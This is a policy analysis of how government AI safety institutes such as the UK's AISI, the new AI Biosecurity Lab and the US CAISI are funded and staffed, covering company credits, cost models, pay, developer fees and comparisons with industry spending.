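A credit's value to the lab depends on what the lab would otherwise have bought. If the lab would have spent £30 million on models, it saves £30 million, even if the credit is larger. It may do useful extra work with the rest, but it would not have paid full price for that work.

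The lab may not be able to use £200 million of credits. If the money and credits had to last five years, the lab would have £20 million a year in cash and up to £40 million a year in credits. At £250,000 per researcher, the cash would pay for at most 80 people, with nothing left for equipment. To use all the credits, each researcher would have to use £500,000 of them a year, twice the cost of employing that researcher. They could do that by running many AI agents on long searches, but a biology lab also has to check results by experiment, which takes time and money that credits do not provide.

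A credit in pounds also buys more usage if the company cuts its prices, and runs out sooner if the lab moves to a newer, more expensive model.

### What "up to" commits anyone to

Anthropic's contribution is "up to £100 million", which guarantees no minimum, like the "up to" in CAISI's budget. The Cabinet Office lists OpenAI's £100 million without that qualifier. At most £100 million of the companies' £200 million is therefore firm, and the rest depends on how much Anthropic provides.

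A company that offers credits can only promise "up to" a certain amount, because it cannot know how much the lab will use. That promise would be quite solid if the lab could draw on the credits whenever it wanted, but much weaker if Anthropic could decide each year how much to release. The government has not said which arrangement applies, or whether the companies have signed contracts.

Google DeepMind's commitment is less firm. Its scientists "will partner" with the lab on research, but the company says only that it will "look to provide" access to its models.

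The public £100 million has no "up to", but like other British funding announcements it is not legally binding.

### Period, governance and conditions

Stan reported that the government announced the lab without naming a director, a site or a start date, or saying how many years the £100 million would cover. The government had also given no period for the taskforce's £100 million in 2023. The lab would get £50 million a year if its money were spread over two years, but £10 million a year if it were spread over ten.

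The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office compared it with AISI because it should attract technical talent from industry and universities and have enough autonomy to work as quickly as a company. But AISI is part of a government department. Being outside government should make it easier for the lab to set its own pay and accept donations, and the government intends to bring in philanthropic money. It also makes the lab less directly accountable to Parliament. Ministers answer directly for AISI's work, but would normally control an independent body through the terms of its grant.

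Those terms are not public. A scientific advisory committee will draw on academia, industry and charities, but the government has not yet named the committee's members or explained its powers. It has also not said who will appoint the lab's board or what results the lab must show to get more money, whereas AISI's first promise of yearly funding came with a condition.

Some of these gaps are normal for a body the government had only just announced. The financial gaps are harder to excuse, since the government must have had some period in mind when it chose £100 million.

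### Earlier contributions in kind

Companies had contributed to British AI safety work in kind since 2023. In June of that year, Prime Minister Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not put a monetary value on this access, which would have been difficult because unreleased models are not for sale. The pledge included no timetable and no way for the taskforce to enforce it.

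AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, received more ordinary contributions. It funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's backing at more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, which pay for time on its computers. Private investors would also fund companies working on alignment.

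Amazon's credits make up at most a third of the £15 million, if they are included in it, whereas company support could make up two-thirds of the Biosecurity Lab's funding. Cloud credits also give researchers more freedom than OpenAI's credits. A university team can use Amazon's computers to run any model that is available to download, whereas OpenAI's credits pay for OpenAI's services.

The project's backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, two British research funders, several philanthropic organisations and Anthropic. The release did not list the amount each contributed, so it is unclear how much the project depended on companies.

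Ten days before ministers announced the lab, Nvidia promised $250 million of compute for British research on the safety of AI agents. University laboratories will receive $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At Reuters's exchange rate that month, the total is about £187 million, close to the combined maximum from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's offer is easier to plan around because it has a yearly amount and an end date. It also creates a smaller conflict of interest, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and the researchers will study how AI agents behave.

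In the United States, legislators have proposed a foundation through which industry and charities could support NIST. It could give CAISI a source of money besides Congress, and companies would not have to pay CAISI directly. How well this protected CAISI's independence would depend on the foundation's rules. If AI developers supplied most of the money and could choose which projects it went to, CAISI would still rely on the companies whose models it tests.

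### Dependence on the companies

A public body that relies on a company's gifts has a reason not to offend it. Even without a threat, staff who know that next year's credits depend on goodwill may soften a report, delay it, or choose a different subject. The lab also has more at stake than Anthropic. The company's maximum contribution equals about 1% of the more than $12 billion in operating expenses that Reuters reported for its previous year, but it would be as large as the lab's entire public funding.

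The lab can also become dependent on the companies through ordinary work, because its staff will write software and design methods around the models they can use for free. When the credits run out, the lab will have to ask for more, pay the full price, or rebuild its tools around another company's models. The companies gain a prominent user and can cite the partnership when ministers consider regulating them.

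This risk is greater for a body that judges models than for one that uses them. A finding by AISI that a model is dangerous could delay its release, while a vaccine researcher's opinion of a model has little consequence for its developer. But the lab will also help the medicines regulator, the MHRA, work out how to regulate medicines designed by AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in those rules if scientists use their models to design medicines. The lab will also study biological risks that advances in AI make worse, and some of that research could reflect badly on its supporters.

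Ministers presented the package as a way to make Britain less dependent on others, which created a further difficulty because the new lab's two largest outside supporters are American companies. Koopman reported that Chancellor John Healey promised MPs an approach built on security and sovereignty. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". His wording allows for some reliance on foreign technology, and the package included £60 million to invest in British AI companies, but the lab's early work will probably depend on American models.

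The main argument for accepting such help is that the government cannot get some of it anywhere else. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised the lab "trusted" access, which usually means that a company lets vetted users do things its safeguards would block for the public. A lab that works on dangerous pathogens needs this because it has little use for a model that refuses detailed questions about viruses. Only the developer can change those safeguards or provide an unreleased model for pre-deployment testing.

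This argument is strong for access but much weaker for credits. Any customer can buy ordinary use of a released model, so the government could have accepted trusted access as a favour and paid for the usage itself. As a customer, it would have had a contract and could have switched suppliers. The cost would have been considerable if the lab needed close to £200 million of usage, though a lab that had to pay would probably use less.

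Access to companies' models doesn't have to be voluntary, since the EU's AI Office can require it by law. That power would suit a testing institute like AISI better than a research lab, because it is meant for supervision and would not oblige a company to support years of vaccine research.

The lab has some protection against dependence on AI companies. Public money pays for its staff and buildings, so no company can close it by withdrawing. Two competing companies supply its credits, and it may get models from two more. Philanthropic money could reduce its dependence further if the donors have no large stake in AI companies.

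The advisory committee may also help, though it will include people from industry, and the government has not said whether employees of the lab's supporters can join. The Alignment Project allowed something similar, as one of its seven advisers was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. This is hard to avoid completely in a small field, but the government could still publish the members' interests, which it was slow to do for Ian Hogarth in 2023.

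A written right to publish findings without a supporter's approval, except for details that could help someone build a weapon, would be more important. The government has not announced such a right for the lab or said how much notice OpenAI or Anthropic must give before ending access. If one left, the lab could turn to the other or buy what it needed, but any purchase would have to come out of the same £100 million that pays its scientists.

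## What it costs to staff and equip a government AI institute

Governments have mostly chosen round sums for these bodies, such as £100 million or $10 million, and left officials to work out what the money could pay for. Planners can instead estimate how many people each task needs, multiply by the cost of employing a person, and add allowances for other expenses. The Institute for Progress did this in 2026 for CAISI, which Congress had limited to $10 million a year.

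### Four groups of tasks

The think tank compiled a list of CAISI's tasks from the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement of the renamed centre, then priced two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but could not collaborate with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, or help industry plan for AI incidents. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million a year, could do everything on the list.

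The largest cost in the equipped version is developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. Running the evaluations and monitoring AI progress costs $13.7 million. This work needs many people because a model's performance depends on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try several set-ups. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or guessed the answer to a faulty question. Sharing findings, negotiating international standards and working with industry costs $10.2 million, and bringing AI researchers into government costs $3.5 million.

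The think tank assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. To cover the other costs of employing someone, it multiplied this by 1.8, which is close to the ratio of internal running costs to salaries at NIST. That gives about $350,000 a year per employee.

### The sum forwards and backwards

The four groups add up to $52 million. To reach a full budget, the think tank added support staff, then 10% for other overheads. It then added 10% of the total including overheads for contracts and grants, and 8% of the same total for compute. Each dollar of staff cost therefore adds about $1.30 (1.10 × 1.18) to the budget.

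Adding the allowances to the $52 million alone gives $67.5 million, which is $16.5 million short of the $84 million total. Dividing the total by 1.298 to remove the allowances leaves $64.7 million for staff. If the task figures cover only staff, the $12.7 million left after subtracting the $52 million pays for leadership, operations and support.

| Item | Cost a year | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
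| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, standards abroad, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and support (inferred) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| **All staff** | **$64.7 million** | **185** |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million | |
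| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | |
| Compute | $5.7 million | |
| **Total** | **$84.0 million** | |

The staff numbers are inferred from the costs, and they don't add up exactly because of rounding. The think tank's public spreadsheet has the details of each cost.

The think tank wrote that it allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but the ratio in its table works out to one for every four. The stated ratios would give a total of $74 million to $79 million. The think tank may have applied them separately to several support teams, which would bring the total close to $84 million.

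If the task figures already included the allowances, about 114 people would work on the tasks and 70 would support them. That split is much further from the stated ratios, so the staff-only reading is more likely.

With all the allowances, each employee costs about $454,000 a year. The administration's 2027 request is similar, at $472,000 per post, since it included $16.05 million and 34 new posts to expand CAISI. At $454,000 each, the $10 million limit would pay for about 22 employees, and the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would pay for 44. The limited version would have 57 employees, and Obernolte's $100 million would pay for 220.

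The cost per person is easier to defend than the number of people. The think tank set its staffing levels after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its figures with bodies such as AISI. The people it consulted know the work, but they may also want the field to have more money. Because AISI was one of the models for the estimate, it is not surprising that the total of $84 million (about £63 million at $1.33 to the pound) is similar to AISI's budget.

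The think tank also expected CAISI could use its tests for many years before they needed major updates, which would free the people who built them for other work. This looks optimistic, because *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a system of government approval for frontier AI, notes that models outgrow nearly all benchmarks within a few years. If CAISI had to keep rebuilding its tests, the $24.6 million would be a permanent cost.

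### An F-35, an hour of defence and $850 million

The Institute for Progress compared its $84 million with the price of one F-35A fighter and with a little under an hour of the Department of War's budget. That budget, $831 billion a year, works out to about $95 million an hour. Both comparisons show that the federal government could afford a larger CAISI, but not whether the money would be well spent, since almost any small programme looks cheap beside the defence budget.

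A third comparison seems to be wrong. The think tank wrote that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its total government budget on it as Britain spends on AISI. AISI's £66 million for 2025-26 was about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.35 trillion in annual public spending. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $340 million.

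Getting $850 million requires measuring AISI's budget as a share of about £540 billion in British government spending. The think tank may have counted only departmental budgets, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, while using all federal spending for the United States. Including American state and local spending would raise the corrected figure of $340 million, but total American government spending would have to exceed $17 trillion for it to reach $850 million. The corrected figure still supports the think tank's general point, because it is four times the cost of an equipped CAISI.

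### The same method applied to AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff on its website, along with policy, operations and strategy teams of unstated size. Its 2026 advertisement for technical staff, *Expression of Interest*, sets out five pay levels. Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance, and AISI contributes 28.97% of the base alone to a pension.

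| Level | Salary | Base within it | Salary plus employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £98,700–£108,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £146,600–£156,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £166,600 |

Paying part of the salary as an allowance saves AISI about £14,000 a year in pension contributions for an employee on £110,000, the middle of the scale. The employee can spend the allowance like any other pay but builds up a smaller pension.

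Suppose AISI has exactly 100 technical staff earning £110,000 on average, and 17 support staff on the same pay. Their salaries come to £12.9 million. Multiplying by 1.8 gives £23.2 million, and the think tank's allowances bring the total to about £30 million, half of the £60 million that DSIT planned for 2026-27. (AISI's website still gives £66 million a year.)

The other half probably goes on a mix of staff and other costs. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its policy and operations teams may be much larger than 17 people. It may also spend more on contracts, grants and compute than the American percentages allow. If staff accounted for the whole difference, £60 million would pay for about 233 people, so the method gives a wide range until AISI publishes its total headcount and a cost breakdown.

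Pay also affects the comparison with CAISI, because two institutes with similar budgets could have quite different numbers of staff. AISI's highest advertised salary is worth about $193,000, slightly less than the figure the Institute for Progress used for every employee. With the same allowances, a team of 185 on AISI's average pay in this example would cost about £48 million ($63 million).

### Pay caps and short appointments

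AISI's top salary has not risen with its base pay. An earlier advertisement, republished by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered the same top salary of £145,000, but with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Someone at the top level gains a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 a year at the current rate, but no extra take-home pay. This keeps the budget predictable, but inflation makes the offer less attractive every year.

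In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies, a gap Hogarth had put at ten times. They call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with new jobs such as funding research. Adding tasks without adding people also makes each task look cheaper than it is.

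Pay is only part of the difficulty of staffing an institute. *Certified Safe* cites 2020 research which found that government ranked below universities and industry for growth opportunities, colleagues and freedom to pursue research interests, all of which matter a lot to people with AI doctorates. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. AISI tries to make up for this with time and money for learning, opportunities to publish and access to unreleased models. Some of these benefits cost little, but AISI still pays staff for the time they spend training.

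Ordinary civil service recruitment was another obstacle. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help recruiting specialists who were in high demand, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI has filled some senior posts through exceptions to the normal rules, including a 24-month appointment for a head of testing, listed in the commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).

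Temporary appointments are quicker to make and leave fewer permanent salaries to pay if the budget falls. But the institute has to recruit again when they end, and new specialists need time to learn the work. AISI's careers page now lists two of its best-known early recruits, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as its former chief scientist and former research director.

Raising senior staff's pay would cost less than the American model suggests. If CAISI paid 30 leading researchers $100,000 more each, its salary bill would rise by $3 million. In the model, total costs would rise by $7 million, because the multiplier and allowances apply to every dollar of salary. Pensions and some other benefits do rise with pay, but spending on offices and computers doesn't need to. The legal limit on pay may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the cost of higher salaries.

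### Vetting and secure rooms

An institute that tests whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks may need classified information. Its staff would then need security clearances, as well as secure rooms and computers for handling the material. The cost model has no separate line for these expenses. The think tank based its multiplier on NIST's running costs, and Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of only unclassified evaluations.

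Secure facilities are largely a fixed cost, so they take up a larger share of a small body's budget. A facility that cost $5 million to set up (a purely illustrative figure) would use most of the equipped version's yearly overhead allowance of $6.5 million, or two and a half years of the limited version's allowance of about $2 million. CAISI could avoid some of the cost by working in other agencies' facilities, and the think tank expects it to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the departments of energy and homeland security.

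Clearance requirements also shrink the pool of people an institute can hire at a given salary. AISI can employ technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But its ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A leading researcher arriving from California could start on unclassified work, but might have to wait years to join a project that needs clearance.

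### Compute for testing agents

The 8% allowance for compute gives an equipped CAISI about $5.7 million a year. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of test. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in one short response, but an AI agent works through a long task on its own, often over many steps, and testers may need to repeat the task because the agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

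For example, testers might give an agent 200 tasks, try five set-ups and repeat each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 runs. Testing one model would then cost $10,000 at $1 a run, or $500,000 at $50 a run. DSIT reported in its 2025-26 accounts that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, which is roughly 12 a year since its launch. At $50 a run, testing 12 models would cost $6 million and use up CAISI's whole compute allowance, leaving nothing for developing new tests.

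These prices are invented, and institutes can economise by running cheap tests first and reserving long ones for models that do well. Developers can also provide free usage, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab. But compute costs will not stay at a fixed percentage of staff costs if agents work for longer and testers can start thousands of runs without hiring anyone. A separate compute estimate, based on the number of models, runs and hours, would be more reliable.

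### Supercomputers outside the budget

AISI reports that it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing equipment through the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. One of the machines, Isambard-AI, opened in July 2025. AISI shares this equipment with many other researchers, so its value isn't part of AISI's budget.

Spreading the cost of the equipment over its working life gives a rough value for the access. Over five years, £1.5 billion is £300 million a year before electricity and maintenance. AISI has not published how much of the capacity it uses, but a 1% share would be worth £3 million a year, and a 10% share would be worth £30 million, half its planned budget.

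An institute without free access to supercomputers would need a larger cash budget to do the same work, so comparisons of total spending are less reliable. The Institute for Progress describes an $84 million CAISI as on a par with similar organisations, but that figure includes all the compute CAISI would buy, while AISI may get much of its compute for free. Supercomputers cannot replace every purchase, because although AISI can run openly available models on them, a developer's private model usually runs on the developer's own computers.

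### Charging the developers

Governments could also ask AI companies to pay for the testing. *Certified Safe* suggests fees modelled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion the FDA had for the safety of medical products in 2024 came from fees on the companies it regulates.

The FDA sets its prescription drug fees by dividing the revenue it needs among the companies expected to pay. Application fees must raise 20% of the total and yearly programme fees 80%, according to a 2025 notice in the US Federal Register. For fiscal 2027, an application that requires clinical data costs $4.6 million and the yearly programme fee is $416,857, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

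This method protects the agency's income when the number of applications changes. The application fee rose 9% between 2025 and 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, then fell 2% for 2027 even though the basic revenue target went up almost 6%. Because it relies heavily on yearly fees, the FDA can also keep its staff through a year with few new drugs.

The same formula would work less well for AI because so few companies would pay. To raise $84 million, an institute would need $16.8 million from applications and $67.2 million from yearly fees. With 12 new models a year and six developers, each application would cost $1.4 million and each developer would also owe $11.2 million a year. Large developers could probably afford this, but if one of the six left the market, the institute would have to raise the others' fees or cut its own spending. The FDA's basic target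 for prescription drugs is spread across about 2,900 yearly fees, so losing one makes little difference.

Fees could also give companies influence over the institute. *Certified Safe* warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Congress generally restricts the FDA's fee revenue to specific goals, such as making the approval process less burdensome. Companies might want an AI institute to spend their fees on faster tests rather than on risk research that could lead to stricter rules. A compulsory fee is still safer than a voluntary contribution, because a company cannot withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

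The FDA can charge fees because a company may not sell a new drug without its approval. A developer that disliked a fee from AISI or CAISI could decline to be tested. A compulsory approval system would solve that problem but cost more to run. The Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 people, over seven times as many as an equipped CAISI would.

Fees would also not remove the need to go back to legislators. The law that lets the FDA collect them for prescription drugs expires in September 2027, and Congress must pass a new one covering 2028 to 2032, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. The agency held its first public meeting on the renewal in July 2025, more than two years before the deadline. An AI institute that relied on fees under a similar law could plan further ahead than CAISI can on yearly appropriations, but it could lose most of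 its income at once if a renewal failed.

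## Public budgets beside industry spending

AI companies spend far more than the governments that test their models, but the size of the gap depends on which spending is counted. Two witnesses at one parliamentary hearing in 2023 gave figures for industry spending that differed by a factor of 200.

### Two figures from September 2023

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British AI company, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 had cost "something like $100 million to train and develop". The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, so in principle it could have paid for a similar model. Hogarth told the same hearing that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. The taskforce's budget was equal to 0.6% of the $20 billion.

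Both figures were rough. Brooks worked for a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing that small firms could avoid such costs by building on free models. Hogarth did not say whether the $20 billion was one year's investment or the total so far. The taskforce's own funding probably covered two years.

Comparisons between public budgets and industry spending also go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That was about seven times the taskforce's yearly budget, if that budget was £50 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion, which is about 500 times the £60 million (about $80 million) that DSIT planned for AISI in 2026-27.

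These ratios leave out the extra £120 million announced for AISI in October 2026. Even if AISI spent all of it in one year, its budget would only triple.

### The sums in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Spending by the large technology companies that build data centres totalled $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, 11% more than in the quarter before, and is forecast to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These totals appear to be capital spending. By June, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

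Nvidia makes most of the chips. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, with about 93% of it, or $107.7 billion, coming from data centres. A 13-week quarter has 2,184 hours, so Nvidia sold about $49 million of data centre products an hour. AISI's $80 million for the year equals a little over an hour and a half of those sales.

These industry figures overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money more than once. Anthropic's compute bill includes what it pays to rent computers from cloud companies. The cloud companies' purchases of those computers are capital spending, and part of that spending is revenue for Nvidia.

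Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is more than 11,000 times AISI's yearly budget, but the ratio overstates the yearly difference because the commitments run over several years.

### Why a tester does not need a developer's budget

The comparison with an hour and a half of Nvidia's sales has little bearing on whether AISI can do its job. The developer pays to train a model once, and a tester then uses the finished model. A large part of the industry's spending also goes on running models for customers, which a testing institute does not do. If Anthropic doubled its number of customers, its compute bill would rise steeply without giving AISI any more models to test.

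Some tests require changing the model. Hogarth told the Lords that measuring a model's cyber risk takes people who can fine-tune it (train it a little further) to find the limits of its abilities. Fine-tuning costs much less than building the model. Brooks said that his company had fine-tuned Llama 2, which Meta had paid to train, within days of its release, and that for a time the result was the best open language model in the world.

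Industry spending raises a public tester's costs, above all for staff. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. Anthropic could offer someone ten times AISI's top advertised salary of about $193,000 and still pay out only 14% of its average revenue per employee. This helps explain the pay gap that Hogarth described in 2023, which the industry's growth since then has probably made harder for a public body to close.

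Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. An institute that pays for its usage also benefits from lower prices. But Anthropic also disclosed that it paid significantly more for compute under short-term deals than under multi-year ones. A body such as CAISI, which does not know its budget a year ahead, may struggle to sign long contracts and could end up paying the higher rate.

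The closest comparison for equipment is between the computers AISI can use and an industry data centre. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing equipment worth more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion), or about 5% of that cost. AISI does not need to train a frontier model, and could not do so on its share of the equipment.

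### What it costs to train a model

People often use figures like Brooks's to compare a public budget with the cost of training one model. Many of the published costs for Claude are probably too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported.

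Outsiders usually calculate a training cost by estimating the number of operations and multiplying by a price per operation. If they assume twice as many operations as the developer used, their cost estimate will also be twice as high as it should be.

Invented but plausible prices give a rough estimate of training costs. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. At $4 an hour, it costs $278 million. Most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer operations, so training them would have cost less at the same prices. AISI's $80 million is more than half of the $139 million estimate, so by this measure the gap between public and private money looks small.

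The $139 million is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Besides final training runs, the company pays for experiments, failed attempts and running its models for customers. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which researchers find through experiments before the final training run. A government could rent the chips for that run with $139 million, but it would not have the algorithms.

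Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and Kaplan could not speak for other developers. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Comparisons that use figures from the company's accounts, such as the $10 billion for the third quarter, don't depend on these estimates.

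Cheaper training could increase a tester's workload because more organisations can afford it, and an institute's costs depend more on how many models it has to test than on what each one cost to build. Hogarth told the peers that GPT-3 was the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and that by 2023 there must be more than 100. He expected about ten on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024.

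### What a lab spends on safety

A developer's safety spending is a better comparison for AISI's budget than the developer's total spending, because AISI and developers do some of the same work. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

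Converting that share to dollars requires assuming how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research took about 60% of the two combined. If research took the same share of the $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it cost $6 billion, and 6% of that is $360 million. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $1.4 billion a year on compute for safety.

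Research's share of compute may well have fallen, because Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and the company had many more customers to serve. If research took 30%, safety compute would cost about $700 million a year. Anthropic's safety compute therefore probably costs between 9 and 18 times AISI's entire budget, compared with 500 times for all of the company's compute.

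The estimate uses one week's data, relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, and leaves out salaries. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% does not directly measure its overall effort, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A team of 50 people who read models' reasoning and write tests could do a lot of safety work with few chips. If so, Anthropic's full safety spending is higher than the compute figure, and its gap with AISI is wider.

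No similar estimate is possible for OpenAI or Google DeepMind from these figures, and Anthropic's 6% should not stand in for theirs.

### Independent evaluators and charitable money

The organisations most like AISI and CAISI are independent evaluators, which also employ specialists to test models that other people have built. One of them is METR, an American non-profit that worked with the British taskforce in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. With the overheads in the Institute for Progress's cost model, each employee costs about $454,000 a year, so an evaluator with 30 staff would need about $13.6 million a year, more than Congress has allowed CAISI in any year.

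Budget comparisons between government institutes and non-profit evaluators need adjusting because developers often give evaluators free access and model usage, which keeps their cash budgets low. This help may grow, since Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A government institute also has jobs that a non-profit can decline, such as briefing ministers and negotiating standards with other countries.

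Charitable money could soon exceed public money in this field. Nolan reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. That is 25 times AISI's yearly budget. The charges were non-cash, and employees may give to causes unrelated to AI. But if 5% of the $2 billion reached groups that study or test AI, they would receive $100 million, more than AISI gets in a year. Those groups would then depend partly on the success of a company whose models they examine.

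The $50 million of compute a year that Nvidia promised to British university laboratories equals about 63% of AISI's budget.

### The cost of testing one model

Budget per model tested is a more direct measure of what a public institute can do. AISI has tested roughly 12 advanced models a year. If it kept up that rate and spent its whole £60 million on testing, each model would cost £5 million, or about $6.7 million. The true cost must be lower, since AISI also funds research and advises ministers.

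CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. By the end of that month, its appropriations could have provided at most about $27 million, counting $10 million for each of the first two fiscal years and two-thirds of that amount for the third. That is at most about $670,000 per evaluation, or $920,000 including the entire $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Evaluations vary in depth and one model can go through several, so CAISI is not necessarily ten times as efficient as AISI.

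Even £5 million per model is a small expense for a large developer. It is 0.04% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, which were $17.5 billion. The industry therefore has enough money for outside testing. The more likely limits are the number of skilled testers, the time available before release and the access that developers allow.

A government can also compare the budget with the harm it hopes to prevent. Hogarth reminded the Lords that the WannaCry cyberattack had caused £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. AISI's £60 million a year would pay for itself if its work prevented one attack of that size every 18 months. It is almost impossible to prove that a test prevented an attack, but the comparison is still relevant because the government funds AISI to reduce harm rather than to keep pace with the companies.

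### The figures together

Where possible, the table compares each amount with a public budget covering the same length of time. It converts pounds at about $1.25 for 2023 and $1.33 for 2026. The taskforce's yearly budget assumes an even split over two years, and the 2026 rows use AISI's planned budget for 2026-27.

| Spending | Date or period | Amount | Public budget | Multiple of that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
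| Training and developing GPT-4 | Figure given in September 2023 | $100 million | Taskforce: £100 million in total ($125 million) | 0.8 |
| Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI | Figure given in September 2023 | $20 billion | Taskforce: £100 million in total ($125 million) | 160 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | 2023 | $433 million | Taskforce: £50 million a year ($62 million) | 7 |
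| Large technology companies' capital spending | January to March 2026 | $156.1 billion | AISI: £15 million a quarter ($20 million) | 7,800 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales | Quarter reported in November 2026 | $107.7 billion | AISI: £15 million a quarter ($20 million) | 5,400 |
| OpenAI's compute | 2026 | $50 billion | AISI: £60 million a year ($80 million) | 630 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | AISI: £15 million a quarter ($20 million) | 500 |
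| Anthropic's compute for safety (estimate) | Yearly rate, mid-2026 | $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion | AISI: £60 million a year ($80 million) | 9 to 18 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations (invented prices) | 2026 | $139 million | AISI: £60 million a year ($80 million) | 1.7 |
| Nvidia's compute for British universities | Each year for five years, promised in October 2026 | $50 million | AISI: £60 million a year ($80 million) | 0.6 |
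| Testing one model at AISI (upper limit) | 2026-27 | £5 million ($6.7 million) | AISI: £60 million a year ($80 million) | 0.08 |

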